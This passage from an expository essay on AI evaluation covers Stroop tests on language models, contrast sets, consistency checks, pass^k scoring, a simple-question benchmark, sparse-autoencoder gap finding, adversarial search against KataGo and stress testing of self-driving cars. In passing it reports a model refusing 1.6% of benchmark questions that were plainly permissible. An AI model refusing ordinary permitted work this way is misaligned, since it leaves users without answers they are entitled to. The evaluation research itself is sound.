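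But finding information in a network isn't enough to credit the network with a concept. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can decode features that contribute little to what a network does. On Harding's 2023 account, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, a pattern of activity represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the network uses the information for the task at hand, and the pattern can misrepresent the thing.

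TaxiGPT's map meets the condition about use, since Freitas's interventions showed that the network uses the map to navigate. KataGo doesn't meet this condition in the attack where it gives away two stones, because its network receives information about the superko rule but doesn't use that information in those positions.

The miscounted lists fall between a missing concept and a slip. Qwen 2.5 32B, which failed on lists of 11 items but not on lists of 10, isn't missing the concept of number. But it still lacks full conceptual competence, which requires getting the answer right.

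If a system fails because it lacks information, developers have to teach it that information. If it has the information but another process overrides it, changing which process takes priority may be enough to fix the failure. Waymo tried this when it put staying stopped for a school bus ahead of clearing the bus's path.

### The Stroop test

In the Stroop test, the names of colours appear in coloured ink, and the participant has to name the ink's colour. If the word RED appears in blue, the right answer is "blue". Reading is so automatic that people take longer when the word and the ink conflict, but they stay accurate even on long lists.

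In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (2026), Patel, Wang and Fan gave this test to language models, using images of up to 40 words. *AI fails classic attention test*, the press release from the journal PNAS Nexus, reports that when every word conflicted with its ink, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly with five words, 57% with ten and 15% with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words but fell to 24% with 40. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 had similar trouble. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, reports lower accuracy with 40 words, 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude, possibly because those lists mixed matching and conflicting words.

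The models remained excellent at naming the ink when it matched the word, according to the paper's abstract, which is reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*. That proves little, because a model that read the word and ignored the ink would also be right. A better comparison used strings of the letter X in coloured ink. Dolan reports that the models were nearly perfect on these, so they could see the colours, name them and get through the list. They failed when the word conflicted with the ink, usually by reading the word instead of naming the colour.

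These errors cluster on one feature and disappear without it, just as KataGo's do. But it would be odd to say that GPT-4o lacks the concept of ink colour, since it handled the same conflict nine times out of ten in short lists. KataGo, by contrast, can misjudge a single ring even with far more search than it normally uses. GPT-4o's failure is also too frequent to be a slip, since it got 85% of the answers wrong. It is a systematic limit on performance, which fits neither category.

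Patel and colleagues attribute the limit to a lack of executive control, the ability to keep following a goal despite a strong habit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the Stroop test from an image with no instructions but still got three of its ten words wrong. Models that run code tend to solve the task perfectly. Patel told Dolan that this avoids the test, as a person would by blurring their vision to keep from reading. That is right if the test is meant to measure control, but the code helps show that the models understand the task. Patel also said, "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task," and expected that more training would let them handle longer lists.

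Unclear instructions can add to the errors in tests of this kind. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) deliberately used the question "What color is the word in this image?", which could mean the colour of the ink or the colour the word names. A more specific prompt raised one small model's accuracy, but only to 60%.

The limit also varies between models and tasks. Luo (2025) found that GPT-4o resolved standard conflicts but had trouble when the test stacked one conflict on another, much as people do when their mental resources are limited. In *CogBattery* (2026), which used text instead of images, models' accuracy fell from 92.6% on matching words to 55.5% on conflicting ones, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. For the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, accuracy fell only about nine percentage points more than people's.

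Those nine models also never responded when they should have held back in a go/no-go task, another test of control, whereas people made this error 21% of the time. The text version removed the time pressure that makes the task hard for people, but a general lack of control would probably still have produced at least a few such errors.

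## Which tests separate having a concept from average skill?

An evaluator can test for a concept in two ways. One is to change only the feature on which the concept depends, in which case a system that has the concept should change its answer accordingly. KataGo's creator did this when he broke the ring in positions that the program misjudged and left the rest of the board much as it was. The other is to keep that feature and change everything else, in which case the system should still answer correctly. The questions in an ordinary benchmark differ from each other in many ways at once, so a wrong answer seldom shows which difference mattered.

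### Changing only the concept

A minimal pair is two test cases that differ only in a feature that is central to the concept. A well-known example uses the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and asks what is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Every other word is the same, so a system that doesn't know how size affects fitting has few other clues to the answer.

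Scoring pairs instead of sentences makes the test stricter. A system that always answers "the trophy" gets half of the sentences right but none of the pairs. One that guesses at random gets, on average, half of the sentences and a quarter of the pairs right.

Gardner and colleagues extended this idea in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). They had experts make small changes to questions from existing language tests, usually so that the right answer changed. For example, an expert might change "slow, but it rewards patience" in a film review to "slow, and it punishes patience". The original and its altered versions form a contrast set. Models did worse on the altered questions than on the originals, probably because the original tests contained accidental patterns. If most reviews that mention patience are favourable, a model can learn to treat the word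 as a sign of a favourable review.

It is hard to change only one thing. When Monroe and Chalmers removed the pawn that a chess trap depended on, they also changed the material balance, but this could not explain their result.

### Checklists

Ribeiro and colleagues borrowed a method from software testing in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). Their checklist has a row for each ability that a language system needs, such as handling negation, and a column for each of three types of test. For a program that judges whether restaurant reviews are positive, the tests of negation might include these:

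| Type of test | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The food wasn't good." | The program calls it negative. |
| Invariance | Change "The food in Leeds wasn't good" to "The food in York wasn't good". | The verdict stays the same. |
| Directional | Add "and the service wasn't good either". | The verdict doesn't become more positive. |

The maths problems that the Apple team rewrote with new names and numbers were a large invariance test.

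Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr ran a directional test on bail decisions in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5-turbo the criminal records of 1,560 suspects, together with altered versions that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. At least one decision in each pair must be wrong, even if lawyers could argue about whether the suspect should have got bail.

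### Checks that need no answer key

The bail test works without a known right answer, which is useful when a system is better than the people testing it. Fluri and colleagues call this a consistency check. The evaluator finds questions whose right answers must be related in a certain way, then checks whether the system's answers are related in that way. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

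They tried four checks on Leela Chess Zero, which rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win):

- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, the rating should be the same before and after it.
- **Recommended moves.** The rating should also stay about the same after Leela plays the move it considers best.
- **Board transformations.** If there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
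- **Mirroring.** Swapping White's and Black's positions, along with whose turn it is, changes nothing either.

Leela examined 400 positions before each rating, which is enough for it to play at a superhuman level. The table shows how often two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
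| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A difference of 0.5 is a large mistake, equal to 25 percentage points of expected score. A difference this large occurred after about 120 of the 400,000 recommended moves. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended moving a black rook to e8 and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, it put the chance at 0%, because the move lets White checkmate.

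These failures look more like slips than evidence that Leela lacks the concept of symmetry, since its ratings of a board and the rotated version nearly always roughly agree. However, Leela ran without randomness, so it would presumably repeat each failure in the same position. Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

A system can pass all four checks by being consistently wrong. A program that rated every position a draw would pass. Stockfish could pass while misjudging a fortress, as long as it gave the same wrong rating after every move and in the mirrored position. The checks can therefore prove that a system made a mistake somewhere, but not that its ratings are correct.

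Fluri and colleagues tested language models with questions about the future. The probability that women will hold more than half of the US Senate's seats in 2035 and the probability that they won't should add up to 100%. GPT-4's two answers were off by more than 20 percentage points in 10.9% of such pairs. When the researchers told it to write out the opposite question first and answer both, the rate fell to 2.9%. But its answers to reworded questions became slightly less consistent, and it still usually broke a more complicated rule relating the probabilities of two events. The improvement on one consequence of the concept of probability didn't extend to the others. GPT-4 is an old model, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

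Consistency checks can also compare what a model does with what it accepts. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write logical proofs that software could check line by line. Models often used a faulty step in a proof and then rejected the same step when they saw it alone. A model that does this can recognise the error, so it is more likely that it failed to apply the rule during a longer task than that it didn't know the rule.

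### Success once and success every time

Language models' answers usually involve some randomness, so one wrong answer could be a slip or a systematic failure. Evaluators therefore ask the same question several times. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k.

If a model answers a question n times and gets c answers right, the estimates for that question are

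pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. Suppose a model gets five out of six answers right. There are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to choose four of the six answers, and C(5, 4) = 5 of these contain only right answers, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. With four right answers, pass^4 falls to 1/15, about 7%. In both cases, pass@4 is 100%.

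High pass@k is valuable when someone can easily check the answers, as a programmer can by running the code. If nobody will check, pass^k matters more. To test for a concept, it is most useful to compare the two. A model that answers the same question correctly only some of the time has a high pass@k and a low pass^k. If both are low, the model fails almost every time, so its failures are unlikely to be slips.

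### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google used both measures in *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of simple questions published on 24 November 2026. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt, called the seed, and three variants that are meant to need the same ability and be equally difficult. In one family, the model sees words written in coloured letters. One prompt asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, and others ask about the second letters, the vowels or the second consonants.

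The researchers tested 18 models without tools and collected six answers to each prompt. Their main measure, family pass^4, is the chance that the model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four prompts four times:

family pass^4 = pass^4 (prompt 1) × pass^4 (prompt 2) × pass^4 (prompt 3) × pass^4 (prompt 4)

This is very strict. If a model gives 23 right answers and one wrong one across a family, its score for that family falls from 100% to 33%.

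The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but their family pass^4 ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. The lowest-ranked model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 68.7% on single attempts and 18.6% on family pass^4. Some failures were unrelated to ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, which lowered its family pass^4 by 4.4 percentage points.

The researchers chose prompts that models had trouble with, so these scores don't show how often models fail at simple tasks in general. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and they filtered the variants similarly, using seven models. Sixteen of the 18 tested models came out after the researchers finished collecting prompts, but they may share weaknesses with their predecessors.

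Four people tried each seed, and the researchers kept only the seeds that at least three had solved. Even on these, people were right 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the top models' scores on single attempts. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly. If their mistakes were independent, a person with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. A model can therefore score well below 100% on family pass^4 and still be at least as reliable as a person.

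But different things are difficult for people and for models. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting objects. A language model sorted the errors, and the figure was 72% when a second model sorted them. On the full set of 315 candidate seeds, people did best on the visual ones.

### Random slips or repeated failures?

The gap between 98% on single attempts and 92% on whole families could come from random slips. If a model gets each answer right with probability 0.98 and its mistakes are independent, it gets four in a row right 92% of the time (0.98^4). But family pass^4 requires 16 right answers, which the same model would get only 72% of the time (0.98^16).

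The table compares this kind of prediction with the published results. The third column assumes that all 16 answers are independent. The fourth uses the model's actual pass^4 on single prompts and assumes only that failures on different prompts are independent.

| Model | Single attempts | Prediction from independent answers | Prediction from independent prompts | Actual family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
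| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 8% | 18.6% |

All six models did far better than they would have if their errors were independent, so their errors must be clustered. For the top five, the fourth column is much closer to the actual results, so most of the clustering is on single prompts. These models tend to fail the same prompt repeatedly, but may well get the other three in the family right.

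GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were the most consistent. It gave 73 wrong answers out of 3,264, and only one breakdown of those errors fits its published scores. It got 11 prompts wrong all six times, one prompt wrong five times and two prompts wrong once each. So 71 of the 73 errors came from 12 prompts, and at most two look like slips. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model never got right, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

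Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these tasks, it is rarely because they lack the underlying ability, since nearly all of them solve every family at least once. However, a model gets credit for a family with only one right answer out of 16. A model that always failed three of the four prompts in every family and always solved the fourth would score 100%. The 11 prompts that GPT-6.2 Astra never solved are better evidence about what it can't do.

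But it isn't obvious which ability the model lacks. A model that lacks the ability a family is meant to test should fail several of that family's prompts. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any errors had errors on only one prompt. However, the 12 prompts that GPT-6.2 Astra failed fell into nine families, while 12 prompts chosen at random would usually fall into 11 or 12, so it may have a few broader gaps. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's errors also cluster by family more than those of the top models, partly because it is much worse at whole categories, such as vision.

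Different models often fail on the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three prompts together produced 11 wrong answers. The researchers had checked that this variant was clear and its answer correct, so something about it must be harder for models. It may need a narrower concept than the one the family is named after. For instance, 16% of the failures (counting each failed prompt once per model) involved an object partly hidden or overlapped by another. An evaluator could test whether overlap is the cause by taking a picture of a bunch of keys that a model miscounts and spreading the keys apart. If the model then counts them correctly, the problem is overlap and not counting.

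When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its family pass^4 rose from 55% to 97.5% on maths and symbol problems, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. The maths failures therefore look like limits on performance, since the model could usually solve the problems given more time. The visual failures are more likely to reflect missing abilities, but some could come from how the model receives the image, much as poor eyesight can make a person miscount.

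### A test for one concept

The exam varies the details of cases that require a given ability, but it has no matched cases that don't require it. A test of a single concept should include both kinds of case. One such concept is that something belonging to two groups counts only once in the total. KataGo may have counted the same liberties more than once when it evaluated rings of stones, which would break this rule.

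A system has the concept if it can find the combined size of two or more groups, whether or not they overlap, in any setting where it can do the arithmetic. The evaluator writes down this definition before testing, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results.

**Matched cases.** Each setting has three questions:

- *Overlap:* 12 pupils play chess and 9 play football. 4 pupils play both. How many play at least one? (17)
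- *No overlap:* 12 pupils play only chess and 9 play only football. 4 pupils play both. How many play at least one? (25)
- *Control:* 12 pupils play chess and 9 other pupils play football. 4 of these pupils go home. How many are left? (17)

The first two are a minimal pair, because only the word "only" differs. The control uses the same numbers and the same calculation as the first question, but the system doesn't need to notice an overlap. Simple shortcuts fail at least one of the three:

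| What the system does | Overlap | No overlap | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts shared members once | 17 | 25 | 17 |
| Adds the first two numbers | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Adds two and subtracts the third | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Adds all three | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Without the second question, a system that always subtracted the last number would get a perfect score.

**Surface variants.** The evaluator then writes the three questions for 60 different settings, some far from the usual textbook examples. If one guard works from 9:00 to 17:00 and another from 13:00 to 20:00, at least one is on duty for 11 hours, not 15. In Go, a less familiar setting, three stones in a straight row away from the edge of the board have eight liberties. If the row is bent into an L, adding up each stone's liberties still gives eight, but two of the stones share one, so the chain has seven.

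People should try the questions before any model does. Kelly and colleagues first removed the question families whose seed questions too few people could solve. They then checked the remaining 251 families and threw out 115 because of ambiguous wording, wrong answers, unfaithful variants or similar faults. An evaluator who skips this screening may conclude that a model lacks a concept when the question is faulty.

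**Repeated runs.** The system answers every question five times, each time in a new conversation. A question counts as solved if at least three of the five answers are right. Suppose a system has the concept but slips at random on 1% of its answers. The chance that it fails any of the 120 non-control questions is then about 0.1%. If the rule required all 600 answers to be right, the system would fail 99.8% of the time. The stricter rule is sensible for deciding whether to rely on a system unsupervised, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether the system has the concept.

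The system passes if it solves both the overlap and no-overlap questions in all 60 settings. By the rule of three, a pass gives 95% confidence that the system would fail in no more than about 5% of similar settings. The calculation uses 60 trials rather than 600 because a system's answers to the same question tend to agree. An evaluator with more time should therefore add settings rather than runs.

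The system counts as lacking the concept if it solves at least 57 of the controls but fails one of the other two questions in at least half of the settings. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, so the evaluator should fix them in advance. If the system fails many of the controls, the problem is probably arithmetic or reading, and the test can't show whether it understands overlap.

Intermediate results need further testing. Suppose the system solves the control but fails the overlap question in six settings, and never does the reverse. If the two questions were equally hard, all six would go in that direction only 1.6% of the time, since (1/2)^6 is 1/64. The difference is therefore probably real, but it might be confined to one kind of setting, such as hours or board positions. The evaluator can check by writing more questions of that kind and running the test again.

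The leading models of 2026 would very likely pass the version about pupils, which resembles thousands of school exercises. The less familiar settings would be more informative.

### What these tests miss

Once a test is public, developers may train on it, deliberately or not. The sentence about the trophy has been online for years, so a right answer to it is now weak evidence. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their prompts and kept the other 432 private, which also lets them check for this problem later. The public prompts currently rank the models almost exactly as the full set does, so a new model that ranked much higher on the public prompts than on the full set would probably have trained on them.

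Private questions don't help if a developer trains a system on thousands of similar ones. The system might learn the concept that way, as children do, or it might learn only that family of questions, as AlphaZero did with blocked chess positions. To tell which it learned, the evaluator needs to test it in settings the developer didn't anticipate, which get harder to find as the training data grows.

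All of these designs also require somebody to think of the concept first. Professional Go players writing a checklist for KataGo in 2021 would probably have included eyes, ladders and races between surrounded groups. They would have had no particular reason to include large rings, which rarely matter in their own games, and KataGo could have done very well on their test.

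## How can evaluators find gaps that nobody thought to test?

The program that found KataGo's trouble with rings of stones did so by playing KataGo many times and learning from whatever won, without a list of concepts to test.

### Searching for failures

An evaluator sets up a search by deciding what the searching program may access, what it may change and what it should try to achieve. The Go adversary could query KataGo's network but not read its weights, could play any legal move, and tried to win as many games as possible.

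The difficulty of finding a gap is itself a measure of robustness. Tseng and colleagues measure this difficulty for a Go program as the least computing power needed to train an opponent that beats it in a given share of games, without using more computing power per move than the program does. For a 50% share, this minimum can't exceed the computing power needed to train the program itself, because a second copy would win half of its games. If the attacker can read the program's weights, the minimum is zero, since copying them requires no training. Two such measurements are therefore comparable only if the attackers had the same access.

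Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so the computing power used to find a successful attack is only an upper limit on the amount needed. Successful attacks on repaired versions of KataGo took between 5% and 26% of the computing power used to train those versions, and a better search might need less.

An attack that takes little effort shows that a flaw is easy to reach, but the flaw may not involve anything basic. To judge whether it does, Tseng and colleagues ask whether a person of ordinary skill, taking over at the right moment and without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately have done much better. KataGo fails this test because an amateur facing the ring attack would simply capture the small group inside the ring. The test specifies "deliberately" because some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already dead. That habit could stop the attack by accident,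 but they would lose it as they improved.

An unsuccessful search is only weak evidence that a system has no gaps. The rule of three can't put a limit on the failure rate, because a search doesn't sample cases at random and may have got stuck. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions of KataGo they were attacking. The last adversary beat all of those versions, even though they might have looked repaired after the earlier attacks.

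Searches can also work on models that answer questions. *Differences That Matter* (2025) describes an auditor, a model trained to produce images and questions that another model gets wrong. Starting from 20,000 image-question pairs, the auditor found that a small model, PaliGemma2-3B, was weak at tasks including reading clocks and comparing sizes. The rules of Go determine who won, but a search like this needs a reliable answer to every new question, because an error in the answer key can make a correct answer look like a failure.

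### Looking for weak concepts inside a model

Some gaps may be hidden in the thousands of answers that benchmarks already contain. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) looked for these gaps with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild another network's internal activity from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. A language model then labels each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

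The method scores each feature by the model's accuracy on a benchmark, giving more weight to questions on which the feature is more active:

score = sum of (result × activation) / sum of activations

Suppose a feature has activations of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on three questions, and the model gets only the first wrong. Its ordinary accuracy is 67%, but its score for that feature is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/1, or 20%. The researchers average these scores over all the benchmarks where the feature is active and call the feature a model gap if the average is close to zero.

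A second score, coverage, measures how active the feature is across a benchmark compared with the average feature. A feature with almost no activity is a benchmark gap, meaning the benchmark barely tests it.

Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to five small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3-4B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Their ten main benchmarks covered maths, factual accuracy, reasoning and social bias. They also examined several others, including SWE-bench and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

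The results on coverage are more convincing. With Llama's features, a few concepts dominated the ten benchmarks, and 314 features were missing from all of them. The coverage scores also suggested that MMLU had no questions about the Arab Spring or the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the researchers confirmed this by searching and reading the questions. They found little about compilers or computer security in SWE-bench, and none of the 12 software projects it draws on is a compiler or security project.

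The evidence for gaps in the models is much weaker. Llama's lowest-scoring features included politely refusing requests, dates and times, and the addition sign. But a feature's score is the model's accuracy on questions where the feature is active, so a low score for refusing doesn't show that Llama refuses badly. The researchers also acknowledge that a feature may score badly because it is active on the hardest questions. One low-scoring feature concerned adjusting image contrast. Llama 3.1 8B handles only text, but text about photo editing had activated the feature.

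Chance will also produce many false alarms, since the definition sets no minimum number of questions. If a model gets 60% of questions right and only three questions activate a feature, the model will miss all three 6.4% of the time (0.4³). Among 10,000 such features, about 640 would look like gaps even if the model were equally good at everything. The method flagged more than 8,000 features in Llama, and nobody has measured how many are real gaps.

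A comparison with another tool, AutoDetect, suggests that Bohacek and colleagues' method flags too much. AutoDetect divides maths, programming and following instructions into 116 categories, and it found weaknesses in Llama in 43 of them. The method flagged 42 of those 43, but it also flagged all of the other 73, so it would have matched almost any list of weaknesses in these categories.

The researchers tested one suspected gap. A feature labelled "Foreign languages, names" had a low score in Qwen3-4B, so they gave the model a logic problem about two people. It answered correctly in eight of ten runs when the people had no names, and in three of ten when they were named Omar and Mahmoud. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. The test can't show that foreign names were the cause, because any names might have had the same effect. A third version with the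 names Tom and Peter would have helped separate these explanations.

A more basic drawback of relying on the model's own features is that the method can't detect concepts the model doesn't represent at all, because its dictionary has no features for them. Using a larger model's dictionary might help. When the researchers analysed Llama's results with Gemma's features, they found similar broad themes, though the individual features didn't match one for one.

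### Searching for dangerous driving situations

Developers of self-driving cars keep catalogues of test scenarios for the conditions in which a car may operate (its operational design domain). A car that drives only on city streets needs scenarios with cyclists and parked vans, and its developer has to add new ones before it uses freeways. Waymo builds its catalogue from human crash data, its own testing, expert knowledge and hazards its cars encounter on the road. Waymo (2022) describes staging a situation on a closed track, recording it, and then changing other road users' positions or speeds in simulation until a collision is hard to avoid.

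Adaptive stress testing automates the search for a crash. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes it as a way to find the most likely path to a failure, and demonstrated it on a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. Their program controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. At each step without a collision, it received

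reward = −log(1 + M)

where M measures how unusual the movements and sensor errors were. If the run ended without a collision, the program lost at least another 10,000 points. The best strategy was therefore to cause a crash with as little unusual behaviour as possible.

The simulated car ignored anyone who hadn't yet stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues knew this was unsafe and wanted to see whether the search would exploit it. In one scenario, the car hit a pedestrian who walked almost normally from behind the kerb, for a total reward of −1.7. In two others, the best rewards were −62 and −52, and the pedestrians were to blame because they had moved towards the car. They point out that a designer can't learn what to fix from crashes that are the pedestrian's fault.

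The number of simulation steps needed to find a crash depended heavily on the search method. In the first scenario, reinforcement learning needed about 800,000, while a tree search needed an estimated 490 million. An evaluator who had used only the tree search, with fewer steps, might have concluded that the car was much harder to crash.

Crashes that no driver could avoid are a common false alarm. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) found that stress tests tend to produce these crashes and to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. Adding knowledge about driving to the search produced more varied failures. Evaluators can also compare the car with a good driver. Waymo (2026) does this with Reference Driver (ReD), a model that simulates how a careful, competent person would try to avoid a crash. If ReD avoids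 a collision and the car doesn't, the failure is much more informative.

Lee also describes a version of stress testing that looks for situations in which one system fails and another doesn't. Developers could use it to check a new release against the previous one. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared with a software update, so this comparison might have found it, but only if the simulation had included stopped school buses.

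### How much a better search finds

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, tested two self-driving systems in more than 27,000 simulations. A simple simulator runs quickly but leaves out details such as realistic sensors, while a realistic one takes two to four times as long. The two simulators gave the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other.

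Their program, SimFusion, predicts whether the simulators will agree on a scenario. If it is confident that they will, it uses the simple simulator. Otherwise, it uses the realistic one. The table shows how many failures the realistic simulator confirmed per search, on average.

| Scenario | Time per search | Simple simulator only | Realistic simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 3 hours | 17 | 76 | 247 |
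| Another car cutting in | 2.5 hours | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| Changing lanes on a highway | 6 hours | 6 | 16 | 44 |

A search that finds no failures does little to prove that none exist. Six searches in the simple simulator ran 3,675 cut-in tests and found no confirmed failures, while the realistic simulator found more than 100 per search. SimFusion also misses failures. When the researchers reran a sample of pedestrian tests that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% failed in the realistic one.

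These numbers count failed tests, which can include near misses and repeats of the same mistake. A cut-in test counted as a failure if the car came within half a second of a collision. In the pedestrian scenario, SimFusion found more types of failure than the realistic simulator alone, but its failures were less evenly spread among the types, so many of the 247 were probably variations on the same few mistakes.

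Evaluators can also use near misses to guide their search. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) made small changes to simulated situations in which a self-driving car had nearly failed. This exposed 128.7% more failures than a random approach.

Failures found by a search don't normally show how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic, because the search makes dangerous situations more common. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, corrected for this. They trained the surrounding cars to drive normally most of the time but to make a dangerous move at selected moments. Each crash then counts in proportion to

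weight = probability in ordinary traffic / probability in the test

If a test makes a sequence of events 10,000 times as likely as it is on the road, a resulting crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. In one highway simulation, the method needed about 91,000 tests to produce an estimate that would otherwise have taken 190 million. The estimate's accuracy depends on how accurately the model represents ordinary traffic, and the model may leave out important situations.

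The main limit of searching for driving failures is that the search covers only what testers chose to vary. In Go, the adversary could try any legal move, so it could reach every possible position. SimFusion's pedestrian scenario varied only the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian started to cross, so searching over those three numbers could not have revealed a problem with school buses. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) points out that testers usually choose what a simulation may vary without drawing directly on crash records. Regulators have to rely partly on reports of failures that have already happened, as they did with Waymo and the school buses.

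### Can evaluators read a concept from a network?

Evaluators could also use probes to catch a problem before it causes a visible failure. These are the classifiers that recovered the correct count from models that had miscounted a list.

To count as evidence of a concept, a probe should work on kinds of cases that were not in its training data. It should also do much better than the same probe trained on a network with random weights, since otherwise the probe may be computing the answer itself. Changing the information the probe reads inside the network should also change the network's answers in the way the concept requires. Even then, the evaluator has shown only that the network uses this information in the cases tested.

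An unsuccessful probe is harder to interpret, because the network may lack the information or may store it in a form the probe can't read.

A probe could test the suspicion that KataGo counts the same liberties repeatedly when stones form a ring. An evaluator would train the probe to read the number of liberties of ordinary chains, then try it on rings. A reading of six or nine for a ring with three liberties would support the suspicion. The evidence would be strong if lowering that number inside the network then made KataGo defend the ring. Random readings on rings would be mostly inconclusive, because the probe might have learned something that is true only of ordinary chains.

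But someone has to suspect a problem with liberties before training this probe, so probes are better at explaining a gap than at finding one nobody has thought of. Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts in advance, but an evaluator has to work out what their features mean.

| Method | What it can find | Main cost | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial search | Failures the searcher can bring about with the moves or questions available to it | Training an adversary and running the system many times | Few in games. More where the answer key may be wrong. |
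| Scenario search for cars | Dangerous combinations of the conditions it varies | Thousands of simulations, many of them slow | Unavoidable crashes and failures that occur only in simulation |
| Competency gaps | Topics with low scores and topics that benchmarks leave out | Little beyond running the benchmarks, if an autoencoder already exists | Probably many, from hard questions, rare features and misleading labels |
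| Probes | Whether a network contains information about a chosen concept | Labelled examples and access to the network's internals | Information that the network contains but doesn't use |

Whichever method raises the suspicion, the evaluator needs new cases to confirm it, because the original ones were noticed for the model's errors. To test PaliGemma2-3B's trouble with clocks, the evaluator could show it new clock faces alongside matched pictures of other dials. If it reads the other dials correctly but still misreads the clocks, the problem is unlikely to be its visual perception.

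## What are aggregate ratings good for, and what should be reported beside them?

For many purposes a rating is enough, and looking one up takes far less work than searching for gaps. A tournament organiser can use Elo ratings to arrange close games, because the ratings predict results between ordinary opponents well. A city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis should give Waymo's crash record a lot of weight, even though the cars have mishandled stopped school buses. Benchmark averages for language models are useful too, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

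### One factor behind many benchmarks

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed scores from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models. The 12 benchmarks ranged from graduate-level science questions to tasks that people do for pay. Scores on all 12 were available in July 2026 for 96 model configurations, each being one model at one reasoning setting. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

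Zhu then found the weighted total of the 12 scores that captures the most variation between models. It captured 79.4%. Psychologists call such a total a general factor, and first found one in people's scores on mental tests. For people, it typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

The average also predicts scores on benchmarks that aren't part of it. Zhu set aside each of four benchmarks of economically useful work in turn and predicted models' scores on it from their average on the other 11. With the best-fitting statistical method, the average explained 77% of the variation. Using three factors instead of one number raised this to 81%, so a buyer who looked only at the average would have lost little predictive accuracy.

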